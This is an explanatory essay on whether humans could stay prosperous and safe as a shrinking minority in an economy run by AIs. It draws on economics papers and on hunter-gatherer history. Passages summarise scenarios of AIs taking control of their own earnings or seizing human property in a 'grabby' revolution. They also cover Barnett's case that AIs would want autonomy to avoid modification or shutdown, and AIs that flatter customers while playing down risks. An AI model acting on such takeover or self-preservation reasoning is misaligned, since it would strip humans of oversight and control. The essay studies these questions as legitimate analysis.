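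If almost all income eventually comes from capital, a person's prospects will depend mostly on how much capital they own. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers who would benefit. Until now, workers have gained when the rich invested more. A hammer is of little use without a hand to hold it, so as hammers accumulate, they become less valuable and hands become more so. Robots that can hold hammers would end this. Capital could then multiply without losing its value, and its share of income would rise towards 100%.

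Ownership is already very unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Many others have most of their wealth in their home, which Trammell and Patel think would gain little value from automation.

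In some economic models, wealth gaps widen. If some families save more than others, or have access to better investments, their share of all wealth keeps growing. A family that spends its fortune can't earn it back, because wages are too small. Unless governments redistribute, nearly all wealth eventually belongs to those who were richest at the start, saved the most and invested for long-run growth.

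Trammell and Patel write about inequality between people, but their argument doesn't require the owners to be human. An AI that could hold property might be an ideal long-term saver, since it would not need to spend its savings on retirement or leisure. In the conference slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) gives greater patience and higher productivity as two reasons why machines might accumulate resources under ordinary property law.

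*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which AI can do every essential task without human help and, at first, people own all of the AI. The AI's software can run on any suitable hardware, so it soon stops being scarce, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots.

Then some AIs begin to control their own earnings. Managers may have given them this authority to keep up with competitors, or the AIs may have taken it. As long as the AIs respect human property, humans and AIs accumulate capital side by side in a "dual economy". The AI part grows faster, so almost none of the new wealth goes to people, and the human share of capital tends to zero. Human incomes do not have to fall, and inequality among humans may even decline, since the human economy continues much as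 before.

This is close to the two-rate calculation, and it shows the limits of redistribution. Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in the capital stock, or paying everyone an income funded by taxes on capital. Either policy would help people without property a great deal if humans owned the robots, but neither could redistribute wealth that humans could no longer tax. Growiec and colleagues note that it makes no difference to a country's inhabitants whether profits go to foreigners or to independent AIs.

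Not all models imply that capital owners will receive all income. Philip Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, find that even if machines eventually take over all tasks, whether all national income goes to capital owners depends on a further condition on capital and labour markets. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, argue that under plausible conditions governments could compensate the losers through taxes that do not distort the economy.

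### Labour's share of income today

National statistics already track one quantity in these models, labour's share of income. Trammell and Patel put it historically at 60% to 80% of national income in developed countries, with the rest going to capital. They think the split has been fairly steady because production has needed both workers and machines.

Labour's share of income does not measure AI's share. The rest includes office rents and farm profits, which go to human owners. If humans owned every robot, labour's share could fall to zero while humans still received all the income. AIs could also grow rich without any change in labour's share if they bought stocks from human investors. To see Growiec and colleagues' dual economy emerging, statisticians would have to record how much capital has no human owner.

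A steady labour share would not rule out a sudden fall later. If AI could do most essential tasks but not all of them, the remaining tasks would limit the output of the whole economy, and people who could do them would be very well paid. Trammell and Patel think labour's share could even rise. It would collapse only once machines could do the last of those tasks.

### Land, energy and food

So far, humans have been able to lose most of their share of wealth and still become richer. That depends on whether the economy can make more of whatever people need. It can make more robots and chips but not much more land, and the energy it can collect on Earth is limited.

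In the two-rate example, total wealth grows 364-fold in 40 years while human wealth grows 3.3-fold. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5% today. If that share stays the same, income rises in step with wealth, and the amount of land is fixed, then the rent on an acre also rises 364-fold. Humans who spend the same fraction of their wealth on rent as before can then rent less than 1% as much land, and may not be able to afford enough to grow food on.

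AIs might also make better use of the same resources. At Shulman and Bostrom's ratio, a person would have to outbid 120 digital minds for enough energy to live on.

Korinek's slides treat the problem formally. He describes humans and machines in the same terms, as two kinds of entity that use up resources, supply labour and multiply at a rate that depends on what they receive. Output depends on human labour, machine labour and a fixed factor T, which could be land or energy:

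Y = F(Aʰ × Lʰ, Aᵐ × Lᵐ, T).

Lʰ and Lᵐ are the amounts of human and machine labour, and Aʰ and Aᵐ are their productivity. Korinek asks which combinations of human and machine populations the economy can support. If machines are not very productive, each extra machine uses resources that could have supported humans. If machines are productive enough, they add more than they use, so the economy can support more humans than it could without them. How much of the output reaches humans depends on what they own, or on force. Korinek points out that machines would not have to be conscious to absorb resources, and that an economy could be run entirely by and for machines.

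*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the Darden business school, describes a pessimistic scenario in which super-intelligent entities could come to command so much of the world's scarce resources that most humans fall below subsistence.

Restrepo's proof about wages also fails here, because his zone without AI would need land and energy and would have to compete for them with everyone outside. He answers that even if wages fell, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and he assumes that humans own those resources. A farmer who keeps her land could do very well from the same rise in rents that ruins her tenant. But this answer no longer reassures if AIs own the land or humans sell it to them. One of the policies Korinek lists is a "human reservation", which would give humans restricted property rights. For example, people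 might be allowed to use farmland but not sell it.

How soon scarcity would matter is uncertain. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share of income to stay low for a long time, and Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Growiec and colleagues mention that an AI economy could operate in space, although they seem doubtful. But supply would still be finite. If compute grew by 30% a year, it would rise from today's 10^21 operations a second to Restrepo's ceiling of 10^54 in about 290 years. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to reach 100% eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

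A falling share of wealth is therefore fairly harmless until resources become scarce, when it becomes dangerous, at least for people who own no resources. Barnett said his worries concerned the long run, which is when scarcity would be most likely to matter.

### Competition and what humans value

In the models above, the human share falls partly because humans spend money on living well. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom extends this by asking what kinds of being would win if competition continued long enough.

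He imagines a world of uploads that can copy themselves. Much of what people value, such as humour, play, art and friendship, may do little to help an upload earn money or make copies. Uploads that gave these things up and worked all the time would then multiply faster than the others, until nearly everyone was like them. In another of his scenarios, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software because it works better. The economy might still grow and produce marvellous technology, but eventually there may be no conscious minds left to enjoy it.

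In the disagreement about definitions, Greaves and others would accept a world without humans if the successors had good lives. Bostrom's argument gives them a reason to worry about the successors too, because the competition that could replace humans with AIs could later replace happy AIs with joyless ones.

The process might be very slow. In the two-rate example, humans spent 90% of their returns. A group of AIs that spent only 1% of theirs on art and friendship would grow by 29.7% a year instead of 30%, and its wealth relative to rivals that reinvested everything would halve only once every 300 years. The group could also reinvest everything now and spend more on art and friendship later. As with humans, a group whose share shrinks towards zero can still live comfortably unless it runs short of something it needs. Bostrom's outcome therefore seems most likely if AIs compete for fixed resources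 over a very long time.

The human share could fall faster if the machines themselves vary. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can either make goods for humans or copy itself. Some "mutant machines" copy themselves faster than they should. If buyers can't reliably tell them from machines that work properly, prices no longer direct resources to where they are useful. An economy could then devote more and more of its resources to copying, even though no owner wanted that.

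Bostrom proposed changing what competition rewards. An authority could tax beings that gave up everything humans value and subsidise those that did not. He argued that under some conditions only global coordination would work, because a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose its influence. He called a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world government, a "singleton".

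Trammell and Patel find the same difficulty with taxes on capital. Once factories no longer need skilled workers, their owners can build them almost anywhere, and a country with low taxes might attract so much capital that it outgrew the rest of the world. Other countries would then be too weak to pressure it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI might make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous. Coordination strong enough to work would also be dangerous, because a body that could control competition everywhere might become a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which Greaves gives as an example of an existential catastrophe.

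## Whether a small human minority could stay safe

Barnett expects biological humans to lose their dominant position but still live comfortably. In an online exchange with a critic, he predicted that AIs and people who upgrade their own minds would come to hold most of the world's wealth and political influence. He does not expect biological humans to control the legal system forever. Human labour would become obsolete without any massacre, and people would have time to prepare. They could retire on their property and government benefits, or join the AIs by uploading their minds.

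In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett compares humans in such a transition to a landowning aristocracy living off a highly productive population of AIs. Duvenaud uses the same comparison as a warning, although by his own account the English aristocrats ended up only a little poorer while the country around them grew much richer. Many people might accept that outcome if they could count on it. That depends on whether others would have a reason to keep respecting the property of owners who could no longer work, fight or outvote their neighbours.

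### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Hanson makes an economic argument in his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He first imagines a mild revolution in which AIs seize only ownership of themselves. Since AI wages would stay close to running costs, as in his emulation economy, an AI that owned itself would own little of value. Humans who held land, hardware and patents could do well without owning any AIs. Hanson thinks owners should free their AIs, because they would lose little by it and enslaved AIs might revolt.

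In what Hanson calls a "grabby" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies takes everything, and most humans are killed or starve. He accepts that this could happen, but points out that working adults could already kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks fear stops them more than altruism does. They fear being punished, and each member of a winning coalition would fear becoming the target of the next one.

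Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that humans who live entirely off their property could stay safe even if AIs neither like nor need them. He gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, apart from federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't take Alaskans' property is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. The same fear could keep AIs from taking human property.

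Workers have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to grow old themselves, but no AI expects to become human. AI models do become obsolete, though, and one that expected newer models to outcompete it would have its own reason to support a rule that protects unproductive owners, as long as it could own property and would still be running to enjoy it.

AIs would also have less reason to seize human wealth if it were a small share of the total. If humans own a fraction s of all wealth, seizing it would increase the AIs' wealth by s ÷ (1 − s). Seizing a 50% share would double the AIs' wealth, while seizing 0.9%, the human share after 40 years in the two-rate example, would increase it by 0.9%.

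But a small human minority can still use a large share of a scarce resource. In the world of 10 billion humans and 990 billion digital minds, if a human again needs as much energy as 120 digital minds, the humans use about 55% of the energy that sustains minds. If energy ran short, getting rid of the humans would free enough to more than double the digital population.

Assadi names three situations in which his argument would fail. One AI might become so powerful that it needed nobody else. A group of AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property law among themselves. Or AIs might settle on a rule that only AIs can own things. He gives only a 5–10% chance to a runaway burst of software self-improvement, which could produce the single dominant AI.

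The speed of digital life is a further problem. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening at their historical intervals, but in the time digital minds experience, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose the members of a digital society live 1,000 times faster than humans and go through one wave of expropriation per century of their own experienced time. An 80-year human life would then contain 800 waves. A human with a 99% chance of keeping her property through each wave would have about a 0.03% chance of keeping it through them all.

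Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), in their law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are less optimistic about the law as it stands. Their game-theoretic models put humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other, whatever its opponent does, even though the conflict would be very destructive. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that both sides have something to lose. Assadi supports similar rights but notes that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour. If AIs don't, the gains from trade shrink and human safety depends more on the fear of setting a precedent.

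Barnett makes a related argument in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that even AIs too weak to take over the world would want some autonomy, because humans could otherwise modify them or shut them down at any time. Legal rights would let them pursue their goals without revolt. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also see a case for property and contract rights, but they warn that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

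Human safety depends partly on who makes the laws, because even AIs that respected property law could ruin humans by legal means. For example, a flat tax on energy would cost a human 120 times as much as it would cost a digital mind. Since the tax would apply to everyone on the same terms, it might not frighten other owners the way confiscation would.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control of their institutions even if no AI ever rebelled. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also benefit, less visibly, because economies, states and cultures cannot function without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that this usefulness is most of the reason civilisation serves human interests as well as it does.

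Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because workers spend their wages. If AIs do the work, both reasons weaken. Firms would also hand management decisions to AIs, so fewer humans would be able to notice or object when a company began to act against human interests.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in an interview. He thinks liberal democracy spread largely because countries with free and educated citizens had stronger economies and armies. Once machines can produce and fight, a government could keep most of its power without its citizens' cooperation. Millions of unemployed people would have time to protest, and Duvenaud expects governments to restrict their freedom because the state could not cope with so much agitation.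 If most people lived on public payments from a fixed budget, each group would also gain by arguing that others deserved less.

Culture has worked under a similar constraint. Ideas that stopped people from working or raising children would weaken a society that adopted them, so such ideas tended not to last. If AIs kept the economy running and produced much of what people read and watched, a society could adopt ideas that were very bad for humans and still remain rich and strong.

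If humans lost influence over the economy, politics or culture, they would lose influence over the other two faster, because economic power influences politics and culture, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. Suppose AI-run firms used their profits to lobby for lower taxes and to promote the view that human oversight is wasteful. If they succeeded, governments would have less money to support people, and voters might be less inclined to demand oversight.

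Kulveit and colleagues call the end point an existential catastrophe because humanity would be permanently disempowered, even if nobody intended it. Institutions would keep rewarding the same goals, perhaps growth or military strength, and AIs might pursue them more aggressively than people did. Humans who saw the problem could not effectively correct it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and note that it could fall to 0 while people kept their formal authority.

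By that reasoning, disempowerment would be a catastrophe for humans, but it would be a catastrophe in Greaves's sense only if most of the future's value were also lost. Duvenaud argues that this value would probably be lost, because a process nobody steered would be unlikely to produce a future people would endorse. He expects competition to favour "locust-like" beings that value growth for its own sake, which resembles Bostrom's worry about joyless uploads.

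Duvenaud also admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep a small income forever. He expects a long period in which most people are powerless but comfortable. The danger would come later, when land or energy ran short. The rest of society might then see a family on an acre of land as criminally wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings whom it considered more deserving.

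### Replies and evidence

In his reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve itself, argues that the loss of wages would not by itself take money away from humanity. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, these may be no higher than the cost of running them. If they earn more than that, governments can tax them and give the money to people. Humans with money would also remain the main customers for culture, even if AIs produced nearly all of it.

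Davidson's point about taxes assumes that humans still control the government, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. His better answer to that doubt concerns the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies, who number perhaps a few dozen. If their AIs were truthful and did what they asked, the AIs would warn them before they lost power, and so small a group could probably agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people didn't intend.

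On this view, gradual disempowerment is a more convincing account of how most people could lose power than of how everyone could, since a few thousand owners might hold all the power that once belonged to billions.

Davidson does find one version of the argument plausible. In it, AIs are slightly misaligned but do not seek power, and about 20 leading companies compete to sell them. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People gradually accept that AIs spend part of the economy's output on their own projects. Those who object tend to deploy fewer AIs, so they become a smaller and poorer minority.

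The economist Tyler Cowen was "very far from convinced" by Kulveit and colleagues' paper. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he notes that any individual is already powerless against the rest of society acting together, yet societies rarely combine against a law-abiding person. He sees no reason why AIs in China and America would collude against humans, and expects permanent checks and balances instead. This is a good reply to fears of a united AI revolt, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on collusion. In their account, the harm comes from competition, as rival firms and states each stop relying on people to avoid falling behind.

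Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence declining may organise, strike or change the law, and even the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before it arrives. Davidson likewise thinks a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI to help them. Duvenaud expects resistance too, but predicts that competition with other countries will prevent politicians who promise to keep humans in charge from doing so. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but they don't show that resistance would succeed.

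People would also have to notice the decline in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that humans could lose control over military AI in steps too subtle to detect until their authority is gone. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, so that statistical tracking might reveal it early.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) study patterns of disempowerment in how individuals actually use AI models. They expect human workers to compete first with teams of humans and AIs, and only later with independent AIs. If those teams did better work that reflected human values less faithfully, competition would still favor them, and important work could drift away from what people value. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from the more permanent and structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues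 describe. Evidence about individual users can therefore support an early step in the argument, but it cannot show whether states would abandon citizens they no longer needed.

### Votes that can be copied

If digital minds became citizens, humans could lose political control through ordinary elections. Suppose there were 10 billion humans and 990 billion digital minds, with one vote each. Humans would lose by 99 to 1 on any question that divided the two groups. Even if all humans voted together, they would need about 49.5% of the digital minds to win. They could decide a vote when digital minds were almost evenly split, but digital minds might not be split on whether to tax farmland that only humans need.

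If a country had 100 million human voters and 1 million digital ones, and the number of digital voters doubled every month, they would be the majority after seven months without anyone having to change their mind. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote.

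Even the number of voters may be unclear. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), imagines a humanlike being that can divide and merge at will. If every copy gets a vote, the being can decide an election by dividing beforehand. If all the copies share one vote, those that want to stay separate have almost no say, and merging to regain it might be like dying. *Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further, suggesting that there is probably no clear answer to how many persons such a system contains.

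Denying digital minds the vote would avoid these problems but might be a serious injustice. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imaginary AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She has no say in the laws and economic rules she lives under, and her maker does not let her develop political opinions because they might annoy its customers. If all 990 billion digital minds were like Emma, humans would be 1% of the population and would rule the other 99% without their consent.

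Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing a voting rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans who could copy themselves. They think people would want some limit on voting by copies, and that a person who made a copy might have to share a vote with it. By the same test, it seems hard to justify denying a vote to an emulation that has never copied itself. A sharing rule would need to cover new minds as well as copies, or companies could avoid it by training millions of new minds, each with its own vote.

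### Protections for a minority

A constitution can protect some rights from a simple majority, but most such rules were designed for minorities much larger than 1%. If humans were 1% of voters, a united digital population could pass an amendment that needed two-thirds of the vote, or even 98%. Humans would need a separate veto, and someone would have to enforce it against nearly everyone else.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a "treaty bot", an AI built to uphold an agreement, could do the enforcing. Exact copies of it could keep the same commitment indefinitely. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together, but this fails if either can hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it, but this works only if the designer can make it capable enough. Humans dealing with much more intelligent AIs would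 be the less skilled party in both cases.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve human rights and privileges. Such minds would willingly defend the arrangement and could design their successors to do the same. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's preferences so that they will consent, since many people would object to using genetic engineering to do this to children. The plan also depends on developers being able to give AIs lasting goals.

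Providing for humans might take only a tiny share of total resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a future in which 0.01% of resources go to humans and the rest to digital minds that are far better at turning resources into well-being. They think most humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because total wealth would be so vast. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one possible minimum, a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person, which would come to about 0.0008% for today's 8.2 billion people. But total wealth would have to grow enormously first, and Shulman and Bostrom think keeping such a bargain would be harder than describing it.

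A reserve for humanity would also have to reach people who own nothing. Hanson proposes insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs. It would help only people who had a policy by then, whether they or someone else had bought it, and only if the contracts were still honored. As Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, all of humanity's claims on the new wealth, from shares to tax revenue, depend on whether present laws and property rights survive.

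Limits on copying digital minds would protect elections. They would also protect public budgets, since no basic income could keep up with a population that doubled every month. Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept similar limits if humans could produce a baby every few minutes. Prospective parents might have to post a bond to cover a child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. To enforce such limits on digital minds, governments would have to know what was running on every powerful computer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors that report any crime and then erase their memory of everything else. Every major country would have to take part, as with taxes on capital.

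Humans could instead keep Earth and let digital minds govern other parts of the solar system. Each group could then have full democracy in its own territory, without humans being outvoted by a digital majority. But nearly all the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to them could eventually leave the others powerless in a conflict. The arrangement would therefore depend on the stronger society continuing to respect the border.

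### What human security depends on

The human share of minds matters directly under majority rule, but in most other respects human safety depends on who has power and what they want.

Every protection needs someone to enforce it. If AIs did nearly all the work, they would also do most of the policing and fighting, so humans would be safe only if the AIs with the weapons had a reason to protect them. Those AIs might value human lives or rights, which depends on how people build AIs and on whether competition later changes the AIs' goals. Or they might uphold laws that protect humans because they rely on the same laws for their own protection. That reason would hold only if there were many AIs and they needed one another, and it could fail if one AI or a tight coalition became strong enough to do without the rest.

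Scarcity would strain both motives. AIs that cared only a little about humans might willingly spend 0.001% of their resources on them, but not half. Humans would then be safer if many of them owned land and sources of energy.

Humans will find it easiest to set the terms while they still control governments and armies. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to supervise any autonomous military force jointly, so that nobody can use it for a coup. They also advise against making too many permanent choices before people have had time to reflect. That advice conflicts with setting the terms early, because a guarantee gives a 1% minority little protection if the other 99% can repeal it.

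## The historical record of hunter-gatherers

Hunter-gatherers live mainly on wild plants, game and fish. About 12,000 years ago everyone on Earth did so, and today perhaps one person in 30,000 does. Barnett chose them to compare with humans in an age of AI, but their share of the population shrank for very different reasons in different places. In some places farmers had more children than hunter-gatherers did. In others, new diseases killed people who had no immunity, or settlers killed the inhabitants and took their land. Many hunter-gatherers also married into farming societies or took up other work.

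### Their share of world population

The size of the human population before farming can only be estimated. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* gives a figure of about 4 million, while *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* cites estimates of 5 to 10 million, including about 1 million in Europe. Such figures depend heavily on population density, which has ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 people per square kilometre among recent hunter-gatherers.

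The date when farmers became the majority is also unclear. If 4 million hunter-gatherers had increased by only 0.036% a year from 10,000 BC, there would have been more than 100 million of them by 500 BC, and they might still have outnumbered farmers. If their numbers had stayed near 10 million, farmers would have overtaken them several thousand years earlier.

Hunter-gatherers still held much of the world's land after they had become a small minority of its people. In AD 1500 they occupied a third of the globe, including all of Australia and most of North America, according to *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*. By then there were around 450 million farmers, so even 10 million hunter-gatherers would have been about 2% of the world's people.

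*Hunting and Gathering Societies* (Vejar, 2021) reports a 2003 estimate by Stiles that about 1.3 million people belonged to hunter-gatherer communities. Only 170,000 to 218,000 of them still lived by hunting and gathering, and fewer than 11,000 of those were free of outside influence. The world population was about 6.4 billion, so members of these communities made up 0.02% of it, and those who still lived by hunting and gathering made up about 0.003%.

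Any count of hunter-gatherers depends on who qualifies. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology's *Hunting and gathering* notes that many farmers and herders also hunt and gather, especially in hard times. Other peoples, such as the roughly 40,000 Sandawe of Tanzania, were hunter-gatherers until fairly recently, and including them changes the total considerably. Kramer and Codding, in *Hunters and Gatherers in the Twenty-First Century*, cite an estimate of 1% of world population for the 1960s, or about 30 million people. That is probably far too high and is hard to reconcile with the figure of 1.3 million for 2003.

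Most of the fall in hunter-gatherers' share of world population came from the growth of other populations. Assuming there were 10 million hunter-gatherers before farming and still 10 million in 2003, the growth of world population to 6.4 billion would by itself have cut their share from 100% to 0.16%. Their number also fell about fiftyfold, which brought the share down to 0.003%. Many of those losses were deaths, but some were people who took up farming or wage work. The share measures how many people live by hunting and gathering. It does not measure how many descendants hunter-gatherers left, since everyone alive today descends from them.

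### Being outgrown

Farmers could raise more children than hunter-gatherers. A hunter-gatherer mother often had to carry her youngest child when she moved camp. Without pots for cooking soft food, she also breastfed for longer, which tended to delay her next pregnancy. A farming family stayed in one place, could wean babies earlier, and could put even small children to work weeding or minding goats.

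A small difference in growth rates would have been enough for farmers to overtake hunter-gatherers. Suppose farmers started as 1% of the population and increased by 0.1% a year, while hunter-gatherers increased by 0.036%. Farmers would be half the population after about 7,200 years, although the number of hunter-gatherers would have grown thirteenfold by then.

Farming may not have been the only reason for the population gap between farmers and foragers. *An earlier revolution* uses DNA to estimate the past sizes of populations in sub-Saharan Africa, Siberia, and South-East Asia and Oceania. About 20,000 years ago, long before anyone grew crops, the peoples who later took up farming or herding were already more numerous than those who kept foraging, and the gap then widened.

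Kim, Ratan and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* that the Khoisan of southern Africa were the largest human population for most of the history of modern humans. The Khoisan are now a small minority in the region.

Hunter-gatherers could still be harmed when farmers outgrew them, because farmers needed land that hunter-gatherers used. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* models both populations in prehistoric Denmark, Japan and Iberia, using radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to population size in each period. In all three places, hunter-gatherers declined as farmers multiplied. Farmers seem to have done noticeable harm once there was about one of them for every five to ten hunter-gatherers. Radiocarbon dates alone cannot show whether the hunter-gatherers died, moved away or became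 farmers.

### Absorption in Neolithic Europe

Ancient DNA can show whether hunter-gatherers left descendants among the farmers. Between about 10,000 and 7,000 years ago, farmers from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, spread across Europe. Geneticists extract DNA from the skeletons of later Europeans and estimate how much of each person's ancestry came from these farmers and how much from the hunter-gatherers who already lived there.

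Europeans of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, had on average about 80% farmer and 20% hunter-gatherer ancestry, according to *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe*. The hunter-gatherer share rose over time as farming communities absorbed their neighbours. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* estimates that the farmers' contribution ranged from about 40% to 98%.

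Much of the mixing between farmers and hunter-gatherers happened after the farmers had settled in. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025) traced the farmers' inland route into central Europe by comparing computer simulations with the genomes of 67 prehistoric people, and found that mixing increased locally after the first farmers had passed through.

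Some hunter-gatherers stayed separate from farmers for a very long time. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports that people with no farmer ancestry still lived alongside farmers in north-central Poland around 4300 BC, and that the two populations went on mixing over three millennia. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* found that Neolithic and Copper Age individuals got 9–20% of their ancestry from local hunter-gatherers in Romania and 9–97% in Poland.

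In the Baltic region, people took up farming gradually and gained little or no ancestry from incoming farmers, as *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* notes. Hunting and gathering declined there because the hunter-gatherers' own descendants became farmers.

An average of 20% hunter-gatherer ancestry could result from peaceful mixing or from mass death, so it does not show that farmers killed four-fifths of the hunter-gatherers. If there were four farmers for every hunter-gatherer, and everyone mixed freely and had equally many children, their descendants would have 20% hunter-gatherer ancestry. If hunter-gatherers had once been the majority, famine or massacre could have reduced their share to 20%. Geneticists also cannot tell from a skeleton whether the person's parents married by choice.

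Where farmers and hunter-gatherers have lived side by side more recently, in Africa and in southern and south-eastern Asia, farmers have often absorbed hunter-gatherers on unequal terms. Vejar reports that farming men sometimes marry hunter-gatherer women, but hunter-gatherer men almost never marry farming women. Hunter-gatherers also tend to adopt the farmers' language and customs and become subordinate to them. Over a longer period, most hunter-gatherers in sub-Saharan Africa disappeared as Bantu-speaking farmers spread. *The shaping of human diversity* describes this as population replacement with partial assimilation, which allowed some hunter-gatherer ancestry to survive.

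### Disease in Amazonia

An epidemic could destroy a small community in weeks, far faster than the mixing in Europe, which took many generations. In *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) collected accounts of 117 epidemics in 59 Indigenous societies between 1875 and 2008. Some of these societies also grew crops, so the results do not describe hunter-gatherers alone.

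The median epidemic struck a population of 180 people and killed 18% of them within a year. The average death rate was 25%, and the worst outbreak killed 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria made up three-quarters of the recorded cases. The true average could be higher or lower, because observers may have missed mild outbreaks and those that left nobody to describe them.

Small, isolated societies are especially vulnerable to epidemics. Measles soon runs out of people to infect in a small community and disappears. By the time it returns, most survivors of the last outbreak may have died, so almost nobody is immune. Nearly everyone then falls ill at once, and few people are well enough to find food or care for children. Genetic differences may also make some peoples more susceptible. But survival improved so quickly in the 20th century that Walker and colleagues think immunity, medical care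 and living conditions must matter a great deal.

Epidemics also recurred, on average about every seven years in societies with several recorded outbreaks. Ignoring births and other deaths, three epidemics that each killed 25% would leave 42% of a population. Some peoples lost far more. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports that the Munduruku lost 93% of their population between 1875 and 1956, the Nambikwara lost 90% in eight years, and the Karajá lost 75% in sixteen.

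Death rates have since fallen. Walker and colleagues estimate that epidemics after contact in 1963 killed about 24% of a population in a year, and their model predicts 10% for a contact in 2015. They recorded only four epidemics after 2000. Each killed less than 5%, but two were hepatitis, which kills few of the people it infects.

Medical care can prevent most of these deaths. When outsiders made contact with a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists gave food to the sick and antibiotics to those with pneumonia. One person died. In Peru, missionaries cared well for the Yora for up to six months after contact, but dozens of people died within weeks after the missionaries left.

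Surviving populations often recovered quickly. Within a decade of contact they were growing by nearly 4% a year on average, fast enough to double in about 18 years. A people could regain its old numbers within a few generations and still be a tiny minority in a country whose population had also grown.

### Killing and dispossession in Australia

The eleven ships of Britain's First Fleet reached Australia in 1788. The British claimed that the continent legally belonged to nobody, although people had lived there for at least 50,000 years.

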